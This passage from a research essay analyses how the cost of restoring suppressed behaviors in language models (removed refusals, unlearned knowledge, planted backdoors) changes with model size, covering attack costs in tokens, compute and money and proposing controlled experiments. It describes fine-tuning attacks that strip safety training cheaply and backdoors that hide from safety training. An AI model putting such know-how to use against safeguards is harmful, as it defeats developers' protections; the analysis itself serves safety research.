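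The intervals below account for the several analyses he ran. He counts scale as helpful only if the whole interval for the compute exponent is below 0.9.

| Correction | Exponent in examples | Exponent in compute | Interval in compute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scale helps |
| Risky answers | −0.52 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scale helps |
| Agreeing with the user | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
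| Backdoor, trigger known | 0.01 | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Undetermined |

Even the two favorable results are fragile. Larger models gave fewer false answers before the correction, so they needed less improvement to reach the fixed target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the compute exponent rose to 0.57 and the result became undetermined. The result for risky answers held up under a similar check, but when he repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models, it depended heavily on the smallest model, which lost general ability during the correction and never reached the target.

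The original estimate of the exponent for agreeing with the user relied on a single run at 72 billion parameters. Two more runs at that size reached the target much sooner than the first and moved the exponent to 0.83, but the result remained undetermined.

The pilot makes the first step of the argument more plausible for some behaviors. It can't support the second step, because Canale never tried to restore the corrected behaviors. A correction that takes few examples might last longer in a large model, or a few more examples might undo it just as quickly.

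### Planted behaviors that outlast safety training

The finding closest to the second step comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behavior instead of removing it. Canale cites the same study as finding that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

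There are two reasons to doubt that how well a planted behavior survives safety training tells us much about how well safety training withstands an attack. If it does, larger models may more firmly retain whatever developers train into them, including safety, and an attacker would need more fine-tuning to make them misbehave.

In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor came first and persisted through the safety training that followed. An ordinary chat model instead goes through pretraining, then safety training, then the attacker's fine-tuning. If larger models retain earlier training better, their safety training may be more likely to survive the attacker's fine-tuning. But they may also retain more of their pretraining, which would leave the safety training shallower and easier to undo. The backdoor result is consistent with both possibilities, while the elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues predicts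 the second.

The other difference is what the later training contains. Safety training that never includes the trigger puts little pressure on the model's behavior when the trigger appears, whereas an attacker who wants harmful answers can train directly on them. In Canale's pilot, 128 to 256 safety examples removed the backdoor at every model size when the data included the trigger, but without the trigger the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

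An attacker is in much the same position as a defender who knows the trigger, and that defender needed nearly the same number of examples at every model size. When the defender didn't know the trigger, the backdoor disappeared only in the 3-billion-parameter model and survived in smaller and larger ones, so the pilot doesn't show the steady size trend reported from *Sleeper Agents*. The pilot isn't a close replication of *Sleeper Agents*, though, because Canale put the backdoor in a small set of added weights and froze them. Safety training could counteract the backdoor but couldn't change the weights that produced it.

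The fine-tuning study by Bowen and colleagues directly tested safety training under attack, and its results, except those for Gemma 2, generally suggested that restoration cost falls with scale. Despite the study's problems, that finding deserves more weight than an inference from backdoors.

### When suppressing and restoring both get cheaper

Suppose that larger models do learn corrections from fewer examples. If they also relearn the old behavior from fewer examples, has the developer gained anything? A short calculation helps. Let the two costs be

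suppressing cost = s × N^(−c)

restoring cost = r × N^(−d)

where s and r set the overall levels, and c and d are the rates at which the costs fall. Dividing the first by the second gives

suppressing cost / restoring cost = (s / r) × N^(d − c)

If both costs fall at the same rate, d − c is zero and the ratio doesn't change. This example assumes that the rate of 0.42 from the adversarial training data also applies to restoring. Nobody has measured the rate for restoring, and the starting costs here are invented.

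| Relative model size | Examples to suppress | Examples to restore | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 3,800 | 38 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,450 | 14.5 | 100 |

The ratio is the same if we count computation instead, because model size then multiplies both amounts by the same factor. So evidence that suppression gets easier doesn't by itself show that developers are gaining on attackers. A constant ratio isn't very reassuring either, because an attacker with 40 examples would fail against the smallest model in the table but succeed against the other two.

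The table assumes that the developer stops training as soon as the behavior is suppressed. If the developer instead used 10,000 examples at every size, the model ten times larger than the smallest would get about 2.6 times as much suppression training as it needs. If that raised the number of examples needed to restore the behavior by the same factor, the number would go from 38 to 100, the same as for the smallest model. Under this assumption, with a fixed amount of suppression training, larger models would need more examples for restoration only if the number needed for suppression fell faster with scale than the restoration number in the table. The assumption may well be wrong, since the extra training could raise the restoration number by much less than that, or hardly at all.

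DETER allows a rough check, because both the amount of suppression and the restoration cost are available at four model sizes. Dividing the restoration cost in PubMed tokens by the approximate number of suppression steps gives about 2,800 tokens per step in the smallest model, then 1,700, 2,500 and 1,700 as size increases. These figures show no sign of a rise, so each step added about as much resistance in the larger models as in the smaller ones, or slightly less. The larger models simply received more steps. This is still useful to a developer, since the number of steps grows automatically with the length of pretraining.

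Howe and colleagues compared attack and defense more directly by asking, for each model size, how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the developer uses more computation for adversarial training. When the attacker's computation was plotted against the developer's on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 at every size. If the slope were 0.5, a developer who quadrupled the computation used for adversarial training would only double the computation the attacker needs. For any given model, then, attack gained more than defense when both sides increased their computation.

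The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, however. When defenders used the same amount of computation, larger models took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more computation than defending it. This is the best evidence that scale itself might favor the defender, but it comes from text classifiers attacked through their inputs. The attacker could not change the model's weights, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can.

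## How the unit of cost changes the direction of the trend

Howe and colleagues compared attack and defense by the computation each required, while Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens and Souly and colleagues counted documents. We can't compare these results directly, because a larger model needs more computation per token. As models grow, the cost of restoring a behavior can stay flat in one unit, rise steeply in another and fall in a third.

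### The units and who needs them

The simplest unit is the number of examples, which matters to anyone who has to write or collect them. It also matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models and that screen the uploaded data, since ten harmful examples are easier to miss than thousands. But examples vary in length, so two studies that each used 100 examples may have trained on very different amounts of text.

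Tokens are the best unit for studying how a model learns, because they measure how much training data it needs before its behavior changes. The number of training steps is less useful because it also depends on the batch size.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, which determines how long the job takes on given hardware. The cost in money also includes the price of that hardware, the data and people's time, so money is the right unit for asking what an outsider can afford.

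The last unit is the share of the original pretraining budget, which shows how little restoring a behavior costs compared with pretraining the model. This matters to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because the developer paid for the pretraining. An outsider who downloads the weights did not pay for it, so the share is a poor guide to whether they can afford to restore a behavior.

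### One set of measurements in three units

The smallest and largest models in the DETER study have 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters. After unlearning applied at the end of pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi needed 0.17 million tokens to bring the smallest model up to the target and 0.15 million for the largest. Two approximations convert these counts into other units. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and each model was pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the smallest model:

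compute = 6 × 113 million × 0.17 million ≈ 115 trillion operations

pretraining tokens = 20 × 113 million = 2.26 billion

share of pretraining = 0.17 million / 2.26 billion ≈ 0.0075%

The table gives the same calculation for the largest model, and for both models after suppression during pretraining.

| Suppression method | Unit | 113M parameters | 1,030M parameters | Change | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
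| Unlearning after pretraining | Tokens | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | 0.88 times | −0.06 |
| | Compute | 115 trillion | 927 trillion | 8.0 times | 0.94 |
| | Share of pretraining | 0.0075% | 0.00073% | 0.10 times | −1.06 |
| Suppression during pretraining | Tokens | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 5.4 times | 0.76 |
| | Compute | 264 trillion | 12,900 trillion | 49 times | 1.76 |
| | Share of pretraining | 0.017% | 0.010% | 0.59 times | −0.24 |

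Depending on the unit, these measurements can support the view that restoration cost rises, falls or hardly changes as models grow. After unlearning, the cost hardly changes in tokens, rises eightfold in compute and falls to a tenth of its value as a share of pretraining. Suppression during pretraining is the clearest measured case of a rising cost, but even there the cost falls with scale when divided by the pretraining budget.

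The small drop in tokens after unlearning is too uncertain to count as a trend. It is only about half a fine-tuning step, so an error of one step at either end could turn it into a rise. Even with such an error, compute would still rise more than fivefold and the share of pretraining would fall more than fivefold.

### The conversion rule

The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. If the cost in tokens is a × N^b, then

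compute = 6 × N × (a × N^b) = 6a × N^(b+1)

share of pretraining = (a × N^b) / (20 × N) = (a/20) × N^(b−1)

An exponent of b in tokens therefore becomes b + 1 in compute and b − 1 as a share of pretraining. For any b between −1 and 1, compute rises with model size and the share falls, whether the token count grows or shrinks. Both token exponents in the table lie in that range. So even if undoing safety training takes a falling share of pretraining, larger models may still need somewhat more tokens.

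Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining computation. If every model needed the same number of fine-tuning tokens, this share would still fall in inverse proportion to model size. Only a steeper fall would show that larger models need fewer tokens.

The b − 1 part of the rule also assumes that pretraining tokens grow in proportion to model size. If they grow as N^g, the exponent for the share is b − g. The Pythia models all had the same amount of training text, so g is zero and the share has the same exponent as the token count. Many developers also train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, such as TinyLlama, whose 3 trillion tokens come to more than 2,000 per parameter. When small models get this extra training, g is below 1 and the share falls less steeply.

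When the examples are in the prompt, the factor of 6 drops to about 2 because the model reads the text without updating its weights. The exponent for compute is still about b + 1, although very long prompts take more computation than this formula accounts for. The model also has to repeat this computation in each new conversation, unless the provider stores the processed prompt.

Canale notes that the threshold for the exponent of suppression cost depends on how the budget grows with parameter count N. His threshold of 1 assumes a budget proportional to N, and a budget that grows as N^β has a threshold of β. Pretraining compute at 20 tokens per parameter is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², so its threshold is 2. His result for agreeing with the user was undetermined because its interval, 0.52 to 1.27, includes 1. The whole interval is below 2, so the result would favor scale if measured against pretraining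 compute.

### Published costs in money and GPU-hours

Most early figures in money are upper limits. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports reversing the safety training of Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on a budget of under $200, which included generating the data. The work used a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. A single limit for all three sizes can't show whether the cost rose or fell with size, but it does show that $200 was enough for any of them, despite the tenfold difference in size.

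A year later, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reported separate figures for two sizes of Llama 3. Removing refusals from the 8-billion-parameter model took 5 minutes on one GPU and cost less than $0.50, while the 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The larger model has about nine times as many parameters and took nine times as long, which is what the conversion rule predicts if both models train on the same number of tokens. Volkov wanted to remove refusals without harming other abilities and did not look for the smallest amount of training that would work. The times therefore mostly reflect the extra computation per token and don't show whether fewer tokens would have been enough for the larger model.

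With newer methods, Volkov cut the times for the same two models to one minute and 30 minutes, a thirtyfold gap. Times rounded to the minute are too coarse to give a reliable exponent, but the change shows that the method can affect the apparent trend as well as the overall level.

Computation can also be a small part of the total cost. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) puts the cost of preparing the data at $180, most of it for people's time. Training added $2.10 for GPT-3.5 and an estimated $63.18 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 estimate assumes that training costs 30 times as much as for GPT-3.5, which is the ratio of the two models' prices for generating text. On these figures, a thirtyfold rise in training cost raises the total by only a third, from about $182 to $243.

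The cost of data depends on the number of examples, so it follows the exponent b, while the cost of training follows b + 1. The total can therefore fall with model size at first and rise later. Suppose that the costs for some model are $180 for data and $2.10 for training, and that b is −0.3, so that a model ten times larger needs half as many examples. The total would then be:

| Relative model size | Data | Training | Total |
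|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 | $2 | $182 |
| 10 | $90 | $11 | $101 |
| 100 | $45 | $53 | $98 |
| 1,000 | $23 | $264 | $287 |

In this example, the total cost of restoration falls until models reach about 37 times the starting size, then rises, even though b stays constant. If someone has already published suitable data, there are no data costs, and the total rises with model size throughout.

A more recent figure comes from *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defense against harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. The attacks in that study took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours, while training a base model to follow instructions, without any safety training, would take 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours. The paper describes this as 270 to 1,400 times as much, but both ratios use the 1.83 GPU-hour attack. Using the 1.00 GPU-hour attack would raise the upper ratio to 2,560. The "share" unit also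 depends on what we count as making the model, since the attack would be a far smaller share of pretraining than of instruction tuning.

### Why the money figure moves

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) is one reason these costs are so low. It freezes a large weight matrix, trains two much thinner ones and adds their product to the original. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin matrices of width 16 contain about 131,000 in total, 1/128 as many.

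Low-rank training greatly reduces the memory needed, because full fine-tuning has to store several extra numbers for every weight it trains. Volkov cites a figure of more than 780 gigabytes for fully fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model, which would require about ten 80-gigabyte GPUs. Lermen and colleagues needed only one GPU for a model of about that size because they combined low-rank training with compressed weights. Memory limits also make the cost rise in jumps, since a slightly larger model may no longer fit on one GPU.

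Switching from full fine-tuning to low-rank training hardly changes the number of tokens needed. In experiments on small and medium-sized datasets, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that well-configured low-rank training learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. Compute falls to about 67% of what full fine-tuning uses, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on that work. The factor of 6 in the compute formula consists of 2 operations for running the model forward, 2 for passing the error back through it and 2 for working out how to change each weight. Low-rank training skips most of the last 2, which leaves about 4. The savings in money can be much larger, because full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, while low-rank training needs only slightly more than running it.

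Model design also affects the price. For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the compute formula should be the number of active parameters. In Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, a price list for low-rank fine-tuning, a model with 117 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, costs the same per token as an ordinary model with 4 billion. The largest model on the list has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. It has 700 times as many total parameters as the 4-billion-parameter model and 26 times as many active ones, and it costs 24 times as much per token at the same context length. The price per token therefore grows almost in proportion to active parameters, but only at about the square root of total parameters.

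At the prices on the same list, even the largest measured differences in tokens can amount to little money. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model at the standard context length costs $0.737 per million tokens. The 2.09 million tokens for the largest DETER model would therefore cost about $1.54, compared with 7 cents for the model with filtering alone. This twentyfold difference is important to a researcher, but the expense is trivial for an attacker. The real bill would be higher because these counts cover only the most efficient run. Glarou and Jaggi found that run by trying a range of learning rates and schedules, and an outsider would also have to pay for the failed attempts.

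Hardware prices also change the cost of restoration, even when the model stays the same. Chips normally lose value as they age, which should make restoration cheaper over time, but rental prices rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 35% for Nvidia's H100 and 160% for its H200. A separate data series in the Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) shows the H100 rising from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August.

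H100 rental prices vary even on a single date. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* put the median advertised rate at $3.53 an hour, compared with a transaction price of $2.74. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that one provider, Nebius, had raised its rate from $3.85 to $4.50 at the start of that month. If the longest attack in *Token Buncher* ran on an H100, its 1.83 GPU-hours would cost about $5 at the transaction price and $8 at Nebius's new rate.

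If all the models run on the same hardware, a change in rental prices multiplies the cost by the same factor at every model size, so it changes *a* in the formula but not *b*. Better methods have changed the cost much more than rental prices have. According to Volkov, the time needed to reverse safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

Comparing costs from different years can produce a false trend. If we compared $200 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 2023 with $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024, the scale exponent would be about −1.9. Almost all of that apparent fall would come from better methods, from treating upper limits as measurements, and from including the cost of data only in the first figure.

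## Whether larger models relearn faster or learn everything faster

A larger model may need fewer examples to return to a suppressed behavior because more of that behavior survived suppression, or because it needs fewer examples to learn anything, including things it never knew. Bowen and colleagues mention both as possible causes of their size trend and don't choose between them. They suggest testing whether the trend is stronger for harmful behavior than for harmless behavior, which would help only if the two are about equally hard to learn.

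### How much faster larger models learn

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that larger models reach the same performance in pretraining with fewer training steps and less text. The Chinchilla study of 2022, summarized in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), recommended training somewhat smaller models on more text for a given amount of computation. This is compatible with larger models needing less text to reach a given loss, because the recommendation concerns the best use of computation.

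Fine-tuning is closer to restoration. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned pretrained models and calculated how much data an untrained model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. If the pretrained model needs 1 million tokens and the untrained model needs 50 million, pretraining saved 49 million tokens. With small fine-tuning datasets, this saving followed a power law in model size and dataset size. When the amount of data was fixed, increasing model size eventually stopped improving untrained models but kept improving pretrained ones. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) reviews later experiments on bilingual models, in which increasing model size helped fine-tuning more than adding pretraining text did.

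Larger models also memorize faster. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) found this in every setting tested, and found that larger models tend to forget less as training continues. Better retention could make a suppressed behavior either easier or harder to restore, because a larger model may retain more of the behavior and also more of the training that suppressed it.

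Few recent studies confirm that larger models learn faster. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on the 2020 result to explain sample efficiency. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that most memorization mechanisms form early in training, but this finding is more about when models memorize than how their size affects speed. The claim is therefore well supported for loss and memorization in older models, but less so for the behavior of current ones.

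Larger models' advantage also varies by behavior. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models learned social bias faster but toxic language at about the same pace, and Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of documents to plant gibberish output in models of every size they tested. The amount of data needed also varies by task within a single model. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 30 tasks with 50 to 5,000 examples. Some tasks took a few dozen examples to reach human-level accuracy and others took thousands, and accuracy before fine-tuning did not reliably predict which. We therefore can't subtract one general learning speed from a restoration trend, and instead have to compare relearning a behavior with learning that same behavior for the first time.

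### The never-taught control and the relearning ratio

That comparison needs a never-taught control, a comparable model that never had the behavior. The relearning ratio is then

relearning ratio = restoration cost / cost of teaching the control

A ratio of 1 means the behavior was removed, and a ratio well below 1 suggests it was suppressed. The table uses invented numbers for a small model and for two possible results in a large one.

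| | Small model | Large model, case A | Large model, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples to teach the control | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Examples to restore | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| Relearning ratio | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

In case A, the large model needs a quarter as much training as the small one to restore the behavior, but also a quarter as much to be taught it. The ratio of restoration to teaching stays at 0.2, so faster general learning explains the whole drop. In case B, restoration takes one-sixteenth as much training in the large model. Faster learning accounts for a factor of four, and only the remaining factor of four suggests that suppression is shallower. A study without a teaching control would show restoration taking less training in both cases.

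The same comparison works with exponents. If restoration costs a × N^b and teaching the control costs t × N^c, then

relearning ratio = (a / t) × N^(b − c)

If the large model is ten times the size of the small one, the teaching exponent c is −0.6. In case A, the relearning exponent b is also −0.6, so the ratio does not change with model size. In case B, b is −1.2, so the ratio falls as model size increases, with an exponent of −0.6.

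The ratio also avoids much of the problem of choosing between tokens and compute as the unit, because converting tokens to compute multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor at a given model size.

A minimum test size still distorts the ratio of restoration examples to teaching examples. If researchers never test fewer than ten examples, a model that needs 500 to learn a behavior and two to restore it will appear to have a ratio of 0.02 instead of 0.004. Large models would reach this minimum first, so their behaviors would look more thoroughly suppressed than they are.

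Few experiments measure, at several model sizes, both how much training restores a suppressed behavior and how much teaches it to a control model that never learned it. Glarou and Jaggi's experiments come closest, because their filtered models had learned little medicine and can serve as the control. The ratio of tokens needed after unlearning to tokens needed after filtering alone was 1.3, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.5, from the smallest model to the largest. The number of tokens needed after unlearning fell slightly with size, while the ratio, if anything, rose, but fine-tuning took so few steps that neither change means much. For models whose medical knowledge was suppressed during pretraining, the ratio rose from 3 to about 21. Those models had never learned much medicine, so we can't tell from this rise whether larger models retain more of a behavior they once had.

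### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A control can be expensive because it may require pretraining a second model without the behavior. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that without a reliable baseline, relearning time can't show whether knowledge was hidden or removed. Their test avoids this problem by distinguishing recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge within one model.

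The researchers start with independent facts, so knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. After unlearning all of the facts, they retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. The retraining data doesn't contain the tested facts, so if the model can answer questions about them again, the knowledge must have stayed in its weights. In most experiments, they retrain on 628 multiple-choice questions and test on 157.

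The idea comes from a strict definition of removal, under which the weights and the removed answer have zero mutual information, so knowing one does not help predict the other. For example, suppose a model is made to unlearn that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has truly removed the answer, the weights would not be predictably different in a world where the answer was 1949.

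Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods, mainly to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For facts from pretraining, such as the dates of historical events, the unlearned model after retraining reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, although the percentage somewhat overstates how much came back, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% of that would be about 62%, which is about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

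They also checked that retraining doesn't simply teach the missing facts. A model that had never seen a set of randomly generated birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out birthdays after training on the others. In another check, they stored the birthdays in the first half of the network's layers and confined unlearning to the second half, so the facts had to still be in the network. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

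Facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning were harder to recover. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate for the random birthdays was below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They used only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests a problem with experiments that avoid the expense of pretraining by planting a behavior in fine-tuning and then suppressing it. Such experiments could make unlearning look far more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

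Their test doesn't compare model sizes, and repeating it at several sizes would only partly answer the question. The share of held-out facts that eventually return would show how much each model retained. But the number of examples needed to bring them back could still depend on how fast the model learns, because it has to learn from those examples to stop suppressing the facts it retained.

Relearning may also depend on how the retraining examples are worded. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 unlearn the names of invented authors. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same authors or on questions with the same wording about different authors. The similarly worded questions restored more of the names. After one unlearning method, these questions restored names within a few updates, while the facts about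 the same authors restored none. Deeb and Roger's retraining and test questions share a multiple-choice format, which may have made recovery easier. The shared format doesn't weaken their evidence that the facts were still in the model, because it can't supply a missing date.

### Fast and slow restoration without any information

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the effort needed to restore a behavior can be completely unrelated to how much of the behavior remains.

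Their simplest example is a model with one adjustable number, a. The input X is either −1 or 1, the correct answer is X, and the model predicts a × X. When a is 0, the prediction is always 0, so it carries no information about the answer. The squared-error loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 sets a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

Now let the prediction be a × b × X, where b is a second adjustable number. Starting from a = 0 and b = 1, one step again makes every answer correct. Starting from a = 0 and b = 0, a small change to either number alone doesn't affect the prediction, so the gradient is zero and ordinary gradient descent never changes either number. The two versions differ in how easily they can be restored, even though both start by predicting 0 for every input and contain no information about the answer.

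Rosati and colleagues tested the same effect in a two-layer component attached to a 160-million-parameter language model, which had to sort news articles into four categories. They set the second layer's weights to zero, so the component's output was the same for every article, and multiplied the first layer's weights by a factor they call the scale. This scale refers to the size of those weights, not the size of the model, which stayed the same. They then retrained the second layer until the model classified 70% of articles correctly.

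| Scale of the first layer's weights | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median training steps | 1 | 6 | 31 | 136 | 306 | More than 500 |

The component contained no information about the answer in any of these runs. Recovery was possible because the frozen language model already had features that distinguish kinds of news. Recovery slowed because smaller first-layer weights weaken both the training signal to the second layer and the effect of each change there. Multiplying the first layer by s therefore has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by s². At a scale of 0.02, the effective learning rate is 1/2,500 of its original value, so the slow recovery in the table reflects only a badly chosen learning rate, not resistance. Raising the learning rate 2,500-fold would restore the original one-step recovery.

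The relearning ratio has the same weakness. Rosati and colleagues suppressed the ability to tell two categories of news apart in the very small language model BERT-Tiny. Restoring it took 252 updates on average, while a pretrained control that had never learned the task needed 75 to learn it, a ratio of about 3.4. They then rescaled some weights in one suppressed model without changing any of its outputs. Restoring the ability in that model then took 25 updates instead of 280. Against the same control, the ratio fell from 3.7 to 0.33, which would normally suggest that the behavior had gone from removed to merely suppressed.

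This was a single run, and Rosati and colleagues don't report results for the control with the same rescaling, which might have made the control faster too. The control was also a poor match, with 34% accuracy on the other categories compared with 96% for the suppressed models. The highest learning rate they tried worked best both before and after rescaling, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. But the comparison does show that a ratio's reliability depends on how well the runs were tuned.

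They make a bolder claim about the models of O'Brien and colleagues, that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once this effect is taken into account. In a short fine-tuning run, a similar rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy on its training questions from 58.5% to 69.3%, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. But on questions outside the training set, the filtered model still scored 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered one. The comparison also applies the rescaling only to the filtered model. The run covered fewer than 1,200 questions, while O'Brien and colleagues tested resistance over hundreds of millions of tokens. The result casts doubt on conclusions from short runs at one learning rate, but it doesn't overturn the longer tests.

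For comparisons across model sizes, the amount of retraining needed to restore a behavior is therefore weak evidence of how much of the behavior remains. The typical size of the weights and the best learning rate can both change as models grow, and either change could create a trend by itself. Deeb and Roger's test gives stronger evidence when a model recovers a random birthday that was missing from the retraining data, because the information must have been in its weights, however long recovery took. If the model doesn't recover the birthday, the information may still be there in a form that retraining failed to reach.

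### What a fair size comparison must hold fixed

Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each model size, which Bowen and colleagues did not do, and separately again for the control.

Low-rank training also gave larger models proportionally less capacity in Bowen and colleagues' experiments. They used matrices of width 16 in every model and assumed that the share of trainable weights stays roughly constant, but that share halves, from 1/128 to 1/256, when the original matrix grows from 4,096 to 8,192 rows and columns. This probably made little difference with at most 100 harmful examples, but a fair test would train all the weights or confirm that wider matrices give the same result.

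Pretraining data is harder to hold fixed. If every model is trained on the same text, the small ones get far more text per parameter, and if the amount of text grows with model size, any trend combines the effects of both. A good study would therefore vary size and data separately. It would also train either all the models or none of them with distillation, in case distillation explains the reversed trend in Gemma 2.

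Researchers can equalize the dose of suppression by giving every model the same number of suppression examples or by training each one until the behavior falls to the same level. Developers might do either, so both are worth measuring. Timing also affects relearning. Rosati and colleagues varied when they trained a model on a task relative to its other training, and restoring the task later generally took fewer steps if the model had trained on it near the end.

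The score should separate willingness from ability. The simplest way is to choose a behavior that even the smallest model performs almost perfectly before suppression. If that isn't possible, researchers can count refusals and score the quality of the answers separately.

Every model should relearn from the same data for the same number of steps, and researchers should record its best result during training. Yoon and colleagues show why, using an earlier benchmark that trained on each dataset for one full pass. Larger datasets got more updates, and recovery often peaked partway through training. When they equalized the number of steps and took the best result, the apparent advantage of training on a related topic largely disappeared.

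### An experiment that could tell the positions apart

A decisive experiment could use five model sizes from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, with the same architecture. The test material should be a harmless, invented behavior, such as translating English into a made-up notation, and a few hundred independent made-up facts. At each size, researchers would pretrain one model on text that includes this material and another on text that replaces it with neutral content. Using two notations and two sets of facts would be more efficient, because each model could serve as the control for the material it had not seen.

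The experiment also needs a second kind of control, which has never seen the material but goes through the same suppression training. BERT-Tiny and the DETER models show that suppression can make a behavior harder to learn than if the model had never encountered it. With both controls, the relearning ratio splits into two parts:

relearning ratio = (restored model / suppressed control) × (suppressed control / plain control)

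Each term is a number of examples. The first factor mainly measures the advantage of having once had the behavior, and the second measures how much suppression interferes with learning it. Suppose restoration takes 300 examples, teaching the suppressed control takes 1,500, and teaching the plain control takes 500. The first factor is 300/1,500, or 0.2, so the model kept a large advantage from its earlier training. The second is 1,500/500, or 3, so interference concealed much of that advantage, and the overall ratio of 0.6 makes the removal look fairly thorough.

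Researchers would increase the number of examples of the notation until each model reaches a fixed accuracy. They would use Deeb and Roger's test for the facts and continue until recovery levels off, so that learning speed affects the result less. They should also repeat some runs after rescaling the weights in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged. If the amount of training needed changes much, the search for a learning rate was too narrow.

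A hundredfold range of model sizes makes a moderate trend visible. If the exponent b is −0.3, the largest model needs about a quarter as many examples as the smallest, and if b is −0.1, it needs about 63% as many. If the number of examples needed typically varies by a factor of 1.5 between runs, three independent runs at each of the five sizes would give a 95% interval of about ±0.13 for b. The interval for the exponent of the ratio would be about ±0.18, because the ratio combines two noisy measurements. The experiment could distinguish −0.3 from zero, but not −0.1. The runs would need separate pretraining to count as independent, and researchers should fix the target and the decision rule in advance, as Canale did for the cost of suppression.

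The three positions predict different results, and the position that cost falls with scale needs two rows because it has two possible explanations.

| Position | Restoration cost as models grow | Relearning ratio | Held-out facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls because suppression is shallower | Falls faster than teaching cost | Falls | A larger share |
| Cost falls because larger models learn faster | Falls at the same rate as teaching cost | Stays flat | About the same share |
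| Cost hardly depends on size | Stays flat | Stays flat if teaching cost does, otherwise rises | About the same share if teaching cost is also flat |
| Cost rises | Rises | Rises unless teaching cost rises as fast | A smaller share if removal is more complete |

The third row shows that when restoring a behavior takes the same amount of training at every model size, the result can have two meanings. If teaching the behavior also takes the same amount at every size, as it roughly did for gibberish, size doesn't matter for that behavior. If larger models need less training to learn the behavior but not to relearn it, they are losing more of the advantage of having once had it, or suppression is interfering more with relearning. In the fourth row, the two controls would help distinguish these explanations. If suppression interferes, the suppressed control would need more training than the plain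 one to learn the behavior. If removal is more complete, the amount of training the restored model needs would be closer to what the suppressed control needs.

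## What a falling restoration cost would imply

If restoring a suppressed behavior takes fewer examples as models grow, the size of the drop depends on the scale exponent b. The table starts with a hypothetical behavior that takes 1,000 examples to restore in a model with 1 billion parameters, and shows how many examples it would take in larger models for three values of b.

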